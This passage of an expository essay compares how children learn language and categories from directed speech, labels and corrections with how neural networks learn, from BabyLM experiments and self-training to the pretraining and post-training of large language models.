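Prompt replies and simplified speech may not be essential for learning to talk. Marisa Casillas, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson made day-long recordings of ten children under about three years old in a Tseltal Mayan village in southern Mexico, where adults rarely address babies and children therefore get little of either. People spoke directly to a child for an average of 3.6 minutes an hour, compared with about 11 in similar recordings from North America. The children also heard about 21 minutes an hour of speech between other people. They still began to babble, say words and combine words at roughly the same ages as Western children.

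Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues (2019) estimated that the Tsimane, who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia, talk one-to-one to children under four for less than a minute per daylight hour.

At ten waking hours a day, even 3.6 minutes an hour comes to about 220 hours a year, over forty times the Mandarin that Kuhl's babies heard. Casillas and colleagues also found that directed speech came in bursts, reaching nearly four times the average rate at the busiest times. A child might learn a lot from a few such bursts. So the finding rules out that children need a steady stream of directed speech, but they may still need some.

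The other reply is that a child can say a first word at the usual age and still have a smaller vocabulary a year later. Adriana Weisleder and Anne Fernald (2013) recorded 29 low-income Spanish-speaking families in the United States when the children were 19 months old. Children who had heard more speech addressed to them had larger vocabularies at two and recognised familiar words faster. The amount of speech they had only overheard made no difference. In a Yucatec Mayan village, Laura Shneidman and Susan Goldin-Meadow (2012) also found that children's later vocabulary depended on how much adults had talked to them, not on how much speech they heard overall. These are correlations, and the earlier problem applies here too, since a talkative toddler gets more conversation.

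Children can also learn from overheard speech, however. In a 2001 experiment, Nameera Akhtar and colleagues found that two-year-olds could learn a new word from a conversation between two adults. In 2024, Ruthe Foushee and Mahesh Srinivasan reported that babies in a Tseltal community understood many words although adults rarely spoke to them. Children who grow up where adults don't organise conversation around them may also be better at listening in. In a study of older children by Maricela Correa-Chávez and Barbara Rogoff, an adult showed each child's sibling how to make a toy. Guatemalan Mayan children watched more closely than European American children did, and learned more.

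Directed speech therefore seems to affect how fast a child's vocabulary grows, but children can reach the main milestones with very little of it. These findings may both be right, since they concern different outcomes. The evidence for both is limited, because Casillas and colleagues studied ten children and the vocabulary studies lack experimental control.

### Liking baby talk and learning from it

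Older babies also prefer exaggerated speech, as newborns do. Haga, Fukatsu and colleagues (2024), in *BabyLM Challenge*, cite an early demonstration with 48 four-month-olds. In the much larger first ManyBabies project, reported in 2020, 67 laboratories on four continents played 2,329 babies recordings of mothers talking to their babies and to an adult, and measured how long the babies listened to each. The babies preferred the speech to babies, with an effect size of 0.35 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.42). This was about half the average of 0.67 from earlier, smaller studies, but the effect replicated at large scale, unlike the rule-learning result. The preference was stronger in older babies and in those learning North American English, the language of the recordings. Visser and colleagues note that it was also strongest in the laboratories where babies had to turn their heads to hear the speech.

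Babies may prefer a kind of speech without learning more from it. When the ManyBabies researchers later looked at vocabulary at 18 and 24 months, they found no convincing evidence that babies with a stronger preference had learned more words. The preference could still help all babies equally by making them listen, and comparing babies with one another wouldn't detect that.

Vera Kempe, Mitsuhiko Ota and Sonja Schaeffler reviewed the evidence for a benefit from child-directed speech in 2024. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) summarises that evidence as scarce and drawn from narrow areas, such as the melody of speech, with much less for grammar and word meaning. It would be unethical to raise a group of children without such speech, but researchers can train a language model without it.

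### Speech to children as training text

Besides the sentence-order experiments described earlier, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) compared sources of text in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* They trained two standard model designs on about 29 million words from each source: GPT-2, which learns by predicting the next word, and RoBERTa, which learns by restoring hidden words. As in the AudioLM test above, the grammar test pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, so guessing scores 50%. The word-meaning score is a correlation with people's judgments of how similar two words are.

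| Training text | Grammar, GPT-2 | Word meaning, GPT-2 | Grammar, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations with children | 78.3% | 0.24 | 58.4% |
| Invented conversations with children, written by GPT-4 | 78.5% | 0.42 | 78.5% |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 | 60.8% |
| Film and TV subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 0.42 | 59.4% |

Real conversations with children were never the best source, and for word meaning with GPT-2 they were clearly the worst. Feng and colleagues conclude that children's efficiency probably comes from how they learn, not from the words they hear. They also note that about 90% of the real conversations involved children aged two to five, while the invented ones covered ages up to 15 and had longer, more varied sentences. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) made a fairer comparison by using only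 invented conversations for two-year-olds. With equal amounts of text, up to 3.2 million words, models trained on real speech scored higher on the same grammar test, by 4.5 points for one model size and 2.4 points for a smaller one.

Padovani and colleagues (2025) trained models on either speech to children or Wikipedia in English, French and German. They tested the models on subject-verb agreement, balancing how often the test words had occurred in training. In English, models trained on speech to children got 63% right, and models trained on Wikipedia got 72% to 75%. The Wikipedia models also did better in French and German. Speech to children did help with the grammar of questions, which make up 40% of the English transcripts.

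Speech to children appears to do clearly worse on these tests, but they only check whether a model can pick the better of two sentences. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2026), in *Child-directed speech facilitates production, not comprehension, in BabyLMs*, had models finish sentences instead. A tenth of the way through training, a model trained on speech to children completed "I like to play with my" with "toys", while one trained on educational web pages continued with "be a few of the world". At the end of training, another language model judged whether the completions were acceptable. For openings that children use, it accepted 92.8% from the first model and 44.1% from the second. On a test of agreement, however, the web model scored 91.0% and the model trained on speech to children scored 58.6%.

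Simple sentences are easier to finish without a mistake, which must explain some of the gap. But a model trained only on web sentences of six words or fewer scored 59.9%, so length accounts for less than half of it. The model trained on speech to children also did better on openings taken from web pages, with 44.1% against 21.1%. It probably benefited from training on the same few sentence patterns repeated with different words. Invented conversations with children worked nearly as well as real ones, or better, so the advantage comes from the style of the text and doesn't require a real child.

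It is also unclear whether the style has to be one adults reserve for children. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learned which verb fits a sentence. They scrambled the word order in the training text, which hurts less if a learner can work out a verb's meaning from the words around it. Scrambling hurt models trained on speech to children less than models trained on written text, but the same was true of models trained on conversations between adults. Spoken sentences are short (4.6 words on average to children and 9.3 between adults, compared with about 20 in writing), so even after scrambling, a verb stays near the words that indicate its meaning.

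Families differ as well. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained a separate model on the speech recorded in each of 20 BabyView homes. Each home supplied only about 142,000 words on average, and the GPT-2 models trained on single homes averaged 55% on grammar, while a model trained on all the homes together scored 67%. Apart from the amount of text, the best predictors of a good model were a mixture of word statistics and features of the interaction, a category that includes turn-taking and questions. But they examined 175 features across 25 overlapping datasets, and with so many, some will look important by chance.

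All of these experiments use transcripts, which leave out the pitch that babies prefer, the gaze that shows them what a word refers to, and the timing of replies. The experiments therefore test only whether the words adults choose for children are unusually instructive. These words mostly are not, except for learning to produce simple sentences early.

### Small models with a teacher

In 2025, the BabyLM organisers tried to add the missing interaction through a new competition track, in which a small "student" model could learn from a larger "teacher" model as well as from text. The student could take in at most 100 million words from outside, including the teacher's, and could generate up to 100 million of its own. It had no access to the teacher's weights or probabilities, so it had to learn from the teacher's text or scores.

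*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The language score below covers grammar and comprehension, and the human-likeness score covers tasks such as predicting how long people take to read a word.

| System | Learned from | Language | Human-likeness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Text only | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-2, organisers' interactive system | Text and a teacher's rewritten versions of its sentences | 54.1 | 20.4 | 37.3 |
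| GPT-2, winner of the interaction track | Text and a teacher's scores for its stories | 54.4 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-BERT, best text-only system | Text only | 62.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 |

The organisers concluded that interaction was not yet as effective as ordinary training on text. For 2026 they closed the separate interaction track because it had attracted few entries and none had beaten the text-only ones (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Teams may still use a teacher in the main tracks. The comparison is a little unfair to interaction, because most of the six-point gap between the last two rows comes from GPT-BERT being a better design than GPT-2. Among the systems built on GPT-2, those with a teacher did slightly better on average. They scored higher on human-likeness but a point lower on language.

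*Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry. The student continued a fairy-tale opening, and the teacher gave its story up to three points each for readability, coherence and creativity. Training then adjusted the student to earn more points, with a bonus for length. The scores are supervision because they judge the student's answer, though they don't identify what was wrong with it. After this training, a student that had first read 90 million words wrote stories that the teacher rated above those of a student that had read 500 million words without a teacher. Mayer Martins and colleagues therefore equate one million words of interaction with 410 million words of reading.

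That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the teacher that judged the result had also set the scores the student was trained to raise. On independent tests, the most heavily trained student improved at keeping track of which objects were in which box, from 30.3% to 33.1%, and hardly changed on most others. It told 331,200 stories during training, which would take a child nine years at a hundred stories a day. Feedback did not help a student that had read only 20 million words, and its stories still scored almost zero afterwards. A learner seems to need a fair amount of language before feedback on its sentences can help.

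Other interactive experiments have improved conversation without improving grammar. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model only on exchanges between children and caregivers. It could tell a child's real reply from a random one of the same length 64.3% of the time. Training it to prefer real replies raised this to 68.4%. Rewarding it for replies that resembled a larger model's, or that a larger model rated highly, lowered the score in all four versions. None of these methods meaningfully improved its grammar, which stayed far behind that of a model trained on ordinary text.

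*Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan et al., 2025) takes its title from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a child can do with help but not alone. The student model gained little from a teacher's examples alone. It gained more when training also rewarded it for preferring better replies and kept its replies close to the teacher's. Salhan and colleagues suggest that examples show a learner what good replies look like but not when to use them, though they add that this needs a controlled test.

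One reason for the modest results may be that a network processes every word without needing its attention held. The experiments with a second baby and with silent smiles suggest that prompt replies help babies mainly by holding their attention. If so, such replies will do little for a network, though it could still learn from any information they contain about how well it is speaking.

### What parents' replies reveal about grammar

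Even parents who don't correct grammar may unintentionally react differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) tested which kinds of reaction help a model learn grammar. They used transcripts of real conversations to train a network to predict, from a child's sentence alone, what kind of reaction it would get. For each kind of reaction, they then rewarded a small model, which had already learned from speech to children, for producing sentences likely to get that reaction, and measured how often the model's own sentences were grammatical.

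| Rewarded reaction | Change after 1 million words of reading | Change after 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing the child's sentence pattern ("I eat" → "Mommy eats too") | +7.7 points | +6.0 points |
| Not asking for clarification ("huh?") | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledging ("okay") | +1.7 (not reliable) | +1.7 (not reliable) |
| Showing delight ("that's amazing!") | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Staying on the child's topic | −9.2 | −6.1 |

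Reusing the child's pattern probably helps because adults find it easier to reuse a well-formed sentence than a garbled one. Parents can do this without intending to teach. The bad result for staying on topic is surprising, since the coaching trials encouraged parents to do this. Liu and colleagues suggest that parents often stay on topic to repair a mistake. If a child says "doggie runned" and her mother answers "yes, the doggie ran", the reply follows the child's meaning closely, so a system that rewards close replies will reward the mistake. The same reward made the model use a wider range of words, so such replies may help vocabulary but not grammar.

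None of these rewards reliably improved the model's ability to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. The model may have learned to stick to sentences it could already produce correctly, which would make its output more grammatical without teaching it any grammar. Liu and colleagues also tried an idealised reward that targeted grammatical errors directly, which improved both the model's own sentences and its choices between pairs. So the model could learn more grammar from feedback, but the parents' ordinary replies didn't carry enough information about its errors.

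## What labels and correction add

Parents' ordinary replies carry little information about grammar, but parents also name things, which gives children the correct label. Parents can't name every dog a child sees, so children see most dogs without a label. If labels help children form categories, a few labels must be enough.

### Two names for six animals

In 2019, Alexander LaTourrette and Sandra Waxman published an experiment that varied how many labels children heard, and when. The 96 children, about 27 months old on average, each saw six pictures of invented animals for three seconds apiece. The researchers made the animals by blending two colourful creatures in different proportions, so the six formed a family but differed in colour and shape. With each picture, the child heard a recording that either named the animal ("Look at the modi!") or only drew attention to it ("Look at that!").

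Every child then saw two new animals side by side, in silence. One came from the middle of the family they had just seen and the other from a different family. Children who have formed a category tend to find another member of it less interesting, so they should look longer at the animal from the different family. The score is that animal's share of the first five seconds of looking, and a child with no preference scores 0.50. Each group had 24 children.

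| Pictures that came with the name | Average score | Reliably above 0.50? |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.59 | Yes |
| First two | 0.59 | Yes |
| None | 0.49 | No |
| Last two | 0.52 | No |

Naming two animals at the start worked as well as naming six. Naming two at the end did not reliably work, even though those children had heard the name just before the test. LaTourrette and Waxman propose that early labels start a category, and the child then adds the unlabelled animals to it. The two labelled animals came from opposite ends of the family, so a child who heard one name for both could learn that quite different-looking animals belong together, which is about one bit of information by Hinton's way of counting.

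The evidence about timing is weaker than it appears from the table. If order made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 0.59 and 0.52 would occur about 8% of the time. No group saw only two labelled animals, so the experiment doesn't directly show that the four unlabelled ones contributed. LaTourrette and Waxman point out that a run of unlabelled animals might have made the later labels harder to learn from.

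In *Sparse labels, no problems*, LaTourrette and Waxman (2022) made the task more like life at home, where by one estimate a child has nearly eight kinds of object in view at any moment. They first repeated the version with two early labels, but mixed three unfamiliar gadgets in with the unlabelled animals. The 24 children scored 0.58, so the gadgets did not seem to confuse them. However, nearly all of the effect came from one of the two animal families. Children who saw that family scored 0.66 and the others 0.52, a difference the researchers had not expected.

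Next, 50 children had to learn two families at once, the "modi" and the "toma", from twelve alternating pictures. Those who heard the names with the first four pictures scored 0.60, and those who heard them with the last four scored 0.52. This time the difference between the groups was reliable, though a moment-by-moment analysis of where the children looked found no reliable difference. The case for early labels therefore rests on two modest results in the same direction, from the same laboratory and largely the same pictures. The successful groups did all prefer the unfamiliar item, whereas babies in the syllable experiments sometimes prefer the familiar and sometimes the new.

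Infants don't always need labels to form a category. Althaus and Mareschal (2014), in *Labels Direct Infants' Attention to Commonalities during Novel Category Learning*, found that 12-month-olds formed a category whether they heard a name or some other phrase, while 8-month-olds did not form one in either case. But only the babies who heard names quickly began to look at the part that all the objects shared. *Categorization in infancy* similarly reports that babies without labels attend more to the features that vary.

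Labels probably matter most when the members of a category look very different. According to *Effects of Linguistic Labels on Visual Attention in Children and Young Adults*, they add little for categories like "dog", which children can learn by looking, and more for broad ones like "animal". Words can also distract babies from what they are looking at. A label tells the learner which category something belongs to and directs attention to what things have in common. A parent might also direct attention this way by lining up three toy dogs.

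### Practising a mistake

Bröker, Holt and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying unsupervised learning*, offer a possible explanation for why early labels do more than late ones. They propose that when nobody tells people whether they are right, they learn from their own guesses as if someone had confirmed them, a process they call self-reinforcement. It helps people whose guesses are mostly right, but it harms people whose guesses are mostly wrong, or at best does nothing for them.

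Whether the guesses are right depends on what the researchers call representation-to-task alignment. A learner's representation fits a task if it places things that need the same answer close together and things that need different answers far apart. In their example, most people tell sheep from goats by the wool, but some goats are woolly. The tail is a better guide, because a goat's points up and a sheep's hangs down. Someone who goes by wool will mistake a woolly goat for a sheep and be a little more confident in that mistake next time.

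In an example with invented numbers, p is the probability a learner gives to "goat" on seeing a woolly goat. If somebody says "goat", p moves a tenth of the way towards 1. If nobody says anything, the learner treats its own likelier guess as the answer, so p moves a tenth of the way towards 1 if it is above one half and towards 0 if it is below. Two learners each see 20 woolly goats. One has started to notice tails and begins at 0.6, while the other still goes mostly by wool and begins at 0.4.

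| Goats that somebody names | Final p, starting at 0.6 | Final p, starting at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| All 20 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| First two | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Last two | 0.95 | 0.24 |

The learner with the better start needs no labels. The other needs two, which raise p from 0.40 to 0.46 and then to 0.51. After that its own guesses are right, so it learns as much from 18 unlabelled goats as it would from 18 labelled ones. If the labels come after the unlabelled goats instead, p has already fallen to 0.06, and two labels raise it only to 0.24. Raising it above 0.5 would take six labels in total.

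This matches the order effect in the two-year-olds, but the match depends partly on the starting points. A learner that began at 0.1 would need six labels even at the start. Also, the children who heard no names, or heard them late, showed no preference and no sign of having learned something wrong.

Bröker, Love and Dayan (2022), in *When unsupervised training benefits category learning*, tested the harmful side of unsupervised training on adults over the internet. They designed objects with a body that varied smoothly between two shapes, corresponding to the wool, and small attachments, corresponding to the tail. Only the attachments determined the category. In each block of 16 objects, sorting by the body gave the right category for ten and the wrong one for six. Of 14 people who got no feedback, ten sorted by the body and one by the attachments.

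Another 156 people got feedback on the first three blocks and none on the remaining seven. By the end, 27% were sorting by the attachments, 27% by the body, and the rest by neither. Each block included six objects on which the two rules disagreed. After the feedback stopped, 60% of the people who ended up with the right rule improved on these objects, while 55% of those who ended up with the wrong rule got worse. Most people in the wrong-rule group improved on the objects where the rules agreed, so they may well have felt they were making progress.

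This comparison has a weakness, because the researchers grouped people by how they finished, and groups formed that way will tend to have moved apart even if scores changed at random. A better test is whether scores when feedback stopped predicted what came next, which they did only moderately.

The 2024 review collects similar findings from other kinds of learning. After practising plurals without feedback, younger children who made many errors did worse on irregular ones such as "mice", while older children did better. People learning a movement got worse if feedback stopped while their errors were still large, and kept or improved the skill if it stopped later. Radiologists often don't find out whether a diagnosis was correct, and research on experts suggests that years of experience alone don't reliably improve judgment.

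Easier examples can sometimes replace feedback. People learn to see fine differences without being corrected if they get easy examples first or mixed in with the hard ones. Adults trying to learn to tell apart two foreign sounds, such as "r" and "l" for Japanese speakers, gain more from listening alone if the recordings exaggerate the difference.

Two sets of results fit less well. In rats, exposure without feedback helps more when things are hard to tell apart, the reverse of the pattern in people. One meta-analysis found that tests without feedback help students about as much as tests with it. Bröker and colleagues suspect that students who knew little gained less, and that researchers seldom report this.

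Researchers rarely measure alignment directly and usually infer it from how easy people find the task. The claim that unlabelled practice helps when the representation fits is then close to saying that practice helps people who are already doing well. That is still useful to know, since many people expect practice to help everyone, but the account would be stronger if someone measured the representations first and predicted who would get worse.

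### Programs that learn from their own guesses

Engineers use self-reinforcement deliberately, under the name of self-training, to get more out of a few labels. A program learns from the labelled examples, guesses labels for the others, and then learns from its guesses too. The loss has two parts:

L = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over labelled examples + average of ℓ(f(x), ŷ) over unlabelled examples

Here ℓ measures the mismatch between the program's output f(x) and a label. The label y comes from a person, while ŷ, called a pseudo-label, is the program's own best guess. The program would learn little from guesses that always matched its output, so a common method makes the guess from a lightly altered copy of a photograph and trains the program to match that guess on a heavily altered copy. The method also ignores low-confidence guesses.

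This works if the data form separate groups and everything in a group has the same label, which is called the cluster assumption. One labelled dog is then enough to label a whole group of dogs, and the boundary between dogs and cats runs through the empty space between the groups. But if the program has grouped its pet photographs by background, such as lawns and sofas, a "dog" label on one lawn photograph will spread to every cat photographed on a lawn.

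Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, report a case in which unlabelled images did harm. They used small photographs of ten kinds of thing and a well-known self-training method. With 25 labels for each kind, recognition of cars started high and kept improving as the program learned from unlabelled photographs, while recognition of dogs started low and stayed low. They then cut the labels for five of the kinds, including dogs, from 25 to 12 each. This time, learning from unlabelled photographs made the program worse at recognising dogs than it had been before.

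Zhu and colleagues explain this the way Bröker and colleagues explain the human results. A program that is good at cars gives most unlabelled cars the right pseudo-label and learns from them, but if it is bad at dogs, it learns to give altered copies of the same dog the same wrong answer. Average accuracy over all kinds nearly always goes up, so an engineer who looks only at the average will miss the harm to some kinds. The same thing happened with text, and Zhu and colleagues worry that the kinds harmed could be groups of people.

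Timing matters for programs too. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that the fewer labels a program has, the more entrenched its errors become. Extra pseudo-labels helped more early in training than later. Accurate early pseudo-labels seem to help a program much as early names may help a two-year-old.

Published successes may give too optimistic a picture. Bröker and colleagues note that cases of harm probably go unreported, and that people often remove ambiguous examples from the unlabelled data before training. This filtering makes the groups more distinct, so it is part of the reason the cluster assumption holds.

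### Correcting "mouses"

A child who says "mouses" is applying a rule that usually works, like someone who mistakes a woolly goat for a sheep. Repeating the mistake may strengthen it. Corrections would help, and Gold's proof that some collections of languages cannot be learned from correct sentences alone made linguists especially interested in whether children are corrected.

In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon looked for corrections in recordings of three American children and their mothers. They found that the mothers approved or disapproved mainly according to whether a remark was true. When a girl said of her mother "He a girl", the mother agreed. When another child said grammatically that a Walt Disney programme aired on Tuesday, the mother objected because it aired on another day. Brown and Hanlon found it mildly paradoxical that such children grow up to speak grammatically but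 are not especially truthful.

But parents can correct without disapproving. If a child says "mouses" and her father answers "Yes, those are mice", he agrees with what she meant while supplying the right form, which is supervision whether or not he intends it. In *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, Chouinard and Clark (2003) studied such rephrasings in recordings of five children between two and four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults rephrased faulty remarks significantly more often than they repeated correct ones, whether the error was in pronunciation, word form, vocabulary or sentence structure. They also rephrased more for younger children, who made more errors.

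Chouinard and Clark argue that children notice when adults rephrase their errors. Children sometimes repeat the corrected part, acknowledge it with a "yeah", pick up new information from the rephrasing, or reject the rephrasing when the adult has misunderstood. In an exchange quoted in *Conversation et Reformulation dans l'Acquisition du Langage*, a French two-year-old says that a lorry has "neus". The mother agrees that it has "pneus" (tyres), and the child repeats "pneus".

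The same article reports that adults rephrase 40 to 60% of children's errors before the age of three and a half, but other counts go as low as 15%. Most of these counts come from a handful of children. In *Of Mouses and Mans*, Waller, Yurovsky and Nozari (2024) searched a much larger collection of transcripts for irregular plurals such as "mice" and "feet", and counted the ways parents and grandparents replied to 151 children aged up to four.

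| Adult's reply | After a correct plural | After an error |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the plural ("mouses" → "mice") | 3 | 50 |
| Repeats the child's plural | 855 | 32 |
| Does neither | 1,363 | 115 |
| Total | 2,221 | 197 |

Adults rephrased a quarter of the plural errors. A rephrased plural was almost certainly wrong, since 50 of the 53 rephrasings followed an error. But a child can't conclude much when an adult doesn't rephrase, because the chance that the plural was wrong only falls from 8.1% to 6.2%. Waller and colleagues calculate that rephrasing provides 0.07 bits per plural on average, compared with 0.41 bits from a parent who marked every plural right or wrong. This leaves out the value of hearing the correct word in a rephrasing. But adults also repeated 32 of the errors unchanged.

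The children made little visible use of the rephrasings. After the 50 corrections, they tried the word again only seven times, and five of those times they repeated their own error. These results don't necessarily contradict Chouinard and Clark's, because the two studies count different things. A child's "yeah" counts as acknowledging the correction by Chouinard and Clark's standard but as ignoring it by Waller's. A child can also learn "mice" without saying it right away, so counts of immediate replies aren't enough to determine whether corrections work.

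Experiments on whether correction helps children learn have had conflicting results. In 1997, Matthew Saxton taught children invented irregular verbs, such as "pell" with the past tense "pold". Children who tried the past tense first and then heard the correct form learned better than children who heard the correct form first and repeated it. A year later, he and his colleagues found the same effect over five weeks. However, the children in these experiments knew they were there to learn new words.

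In *Of mouses and mans*, an earlier report of the same project, Waller, Nozari and Yurovsky (2022) built the teaching of irregular plurals into a game. Over video calls, 59 three- and four-year-olds helped an experimenter mend a "dream machine" by describing pictures, for instance as "one snake and two snowmen". Some heard the experimenter use the correct plural before they spoke, and others heard it afterwards. At the start, the children got about 65% of the irregular plurals wrong. Those who heard the word beforehand made reliably fewer errors after the game, and those who heard it afterwards did not. But the difference in improvement between the two groups was not reliable, so the experiment is better evidence that corrections did little than that hearing the word first did more.

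Counting the pictures may have taken up too much of the children's attention, so Waller and colleagues dropped it in a second experiment, in which each child learned some words each way. This time corrections helped, but no more than repetition. The final version of the study, with 99 children in this experiment, also found no advantage for correction. Waller and colleagues suggest that saying the wrong word harms learning, and that a correction at best undoes the harm. In an experiment on adults by Karin Humphreys and colleagues, people who made a slip such as "beg pet" for "peg bet" were four times as likely to make it again later.

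Neither result rules out that corrections matter over years, since all of these experiments were short. But children do stop saying "mouses", usually by age ten, even though adults let most of these errors pass. They often hear "mice" and hardly ever hear "mouses", and Chater and Vitányi's argument about "went" and "goed" shows how a learner could draw the right conclusion from that alone. Correction may speed up the change, but this evidence makes it hard to argue that children depend on it.

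### A dozen labels for each kind

The two-year-olds did poorly when labels came last, but neural networks often do well that way. Engineers first train a network on unlabelled images, then adjust it, or train a readout, with a small set of labelled ones. Time probably explains the difference. The children had 18 seconds to form a category from six pictures and could not go back to them after hearing the name. A network makes hundreds of passes through its images before it gets a label. A child's first year is more like the network's training, because a baby sees many dogs before learning the word "dog".

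*Semi-Supervised Learning of Visual Features by Non-Parametrically Predicting View Assignments* (Assran, Caron and colleagues, 2021) showed how few labels a network can learn from and how it benefits from having them early. Its method, PAWS, makes two altered copies of an unlabelled photograph and compares each with a small random selection of labelled ones. If a copy has similarity scores of 6 with a labelled dog, 3 with a cat and 1 with a car, the guess for that copy is 60% dog, 30% cat and 10% car. PAWS then raises the probability of the most likely answer and trains the network to give the same answer for the other copy.

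The sharpening also keeps the network from giving every photograph the same representation, as decoys do in contrastive learning. If the representations were all the same, every guess would be spread evenly over the possible kinds, and an even guess can never match a sharpened one. Finally, Assran and colleagues adjust the network on the labelled photographs with ordinary supervised training.

PAWS was tested on ImageNet, which has photographs of a thousand kinds of object. With labels for 10% of the photographs, the network named 75.5% of new photographs correctly, about as many as a standard network of the same design trained with all the labels. With labels for 1%, or about a dozen photographs of each kind, it named 66.5% correctly. At 10 bits a label, the 1% set contains roughly 120,000 bits, compared with the 12 million available to AlexNet. In 2021, both results were the best for that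 network design with those amounts of labels. Using labels from the start also meant that PAWS needed only between a quarter and a twelfth of the training that earlier methods did.

People had collected all the unlabelled photographs, though, to illustrate the same thousand kinds in similar numbers, so they included almost nothing that belonged to no kind. PAWS relies on this balance, since part of its loss pushes the network to use every kind about equally often. That rule would work badly for a baby who sees the same three faces most of the time.

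Sam's video is closer to what a child gets, because nobody had sorted it by kind. Here too, the classifier that Vong and colleagues trained on 1% of the labels still got most of its choices right.

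## Graded supervision in the training of AI systems

Language models also learn mainly from unlabelled data. PAWS used its labels from the start, but a language model gets most of its supervision late in training, and in several forms. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model mostly predicts unlabelled text. The later stages, called post-training, shape how the model behaves.

Meta published fuller training figures than most companies for Llama 2, which it released in 2023. It pretrained the model on 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports that post-training used nearly 30,000 demonstrations and 3 million human preferences. Llama 2 had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each token carries at most log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits, and the whole pretraining text at most about 3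 × 10¹³ bits. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so the preferences supplied at most 3 million bits, about a ten-millionth of the pretraining maximum, which is roughly the proportion in LeCun's cake.

### From raw text to a score for every answer

A base model, which has only been through pretraining, continues whatever text it receives. If someone types "How do I wash a dog?", it may answer, or it may write more questions about dogs, because many web pages list questions that way. The text it learned from contains plenty of advice on washing dogs, but nothing in the training favoured giving that advice over continuing the list.

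People choose the data used to pretrain a model. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* lists web documents, code, images, audio and video as pretraining data, and says that Google removed duplicates and filtered the rest for safety and quality. Filtering can remove most of the data. In 2024, for a project called DataComp-LM, Jeffrey Li and colleagues started with about 240 trillion tokens of web text and kept about 4 trillion. Their main filter was a small classifier trained on examples of good text, including questions with clear answers. Selection gives the model no answers, so it is assistance, but in this case the classifier had itself learned from labels.

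The choice of training data can determine what a model learns. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues kept text about dangerous biology out of pretraining. The resulting models learned little about the subject and resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on it. Their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. They could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it.

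In *(Machine) Learning to Be Like Thee?*, Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito (2023) argue that engineers should choose a model's data as adults choose books and films for children, and should sometimes leave out material because it is accurate about an unjust world. They report no experiment. Unlike a model in pretraining, a child can also ask someone about the films she does see.

In the next stage, the model learns from demonstrations. A person writes a question and a good answer, and the model learns to predict the answer token by token, with the same loss as in pretraining. This is supervision because the text now comes from a person showing the model what to do. After a few thousand demonstrations, the model usually answers questions instead of following them with more questions.

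Many people who can't write a good answer can recognise one, so companies also collect comparisons. The model writes two answers, A and B, and a person picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r such that

p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Its loss is 0.45 bits if the person chooses A and 1.9 bits if the person chooses B. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write answers that score highly. The reward model can score millions of new answers, so a fairly small number of human judgments is enough to train the language model on all of them.

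In 2022, OpenAI post-trained versions of GPT-3 on demonstrations and comparisons, then asked people which answers they liked better. A post-trained model with 1.3 billion weights held far less knowledge than the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, but it followed instructions better, and people preferred its answers.

A program can check some answers without a human judge, such as whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes reinforcement learning of this sort on data from reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. Companies rarely publish how much computation they use for reinforcement learning, but xAI's charts for Grok 4 in July 2025 showed about as much as for pretraining.

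A score for the final answer doesn't show how the model reached it, and two mistakes can cancel out. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared scoring final answers with scoring each step, using school mathematics problems. Both kinds of training led to about the same share of wrong final answers, but getting correct reasoning as well required scores for the steps, or a reward model that imitated such scores. In their best system, 3.4% of the solutions with a right answer contained faulty reasoning, compared with 14% in earlier work. Scoring steps takes more work because someone has to read them.

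### Does post-training only draw out what is already there?

In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and ability from pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it a style of answering. To test this, they trained a base model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, with no preferences or scores. People who compared the resulting model, LIMA, with GPT-4 judged LIMA's answers as good or better 43% of the time. If they are right, post-training is close to a readout in the sense used for the vision experiments.

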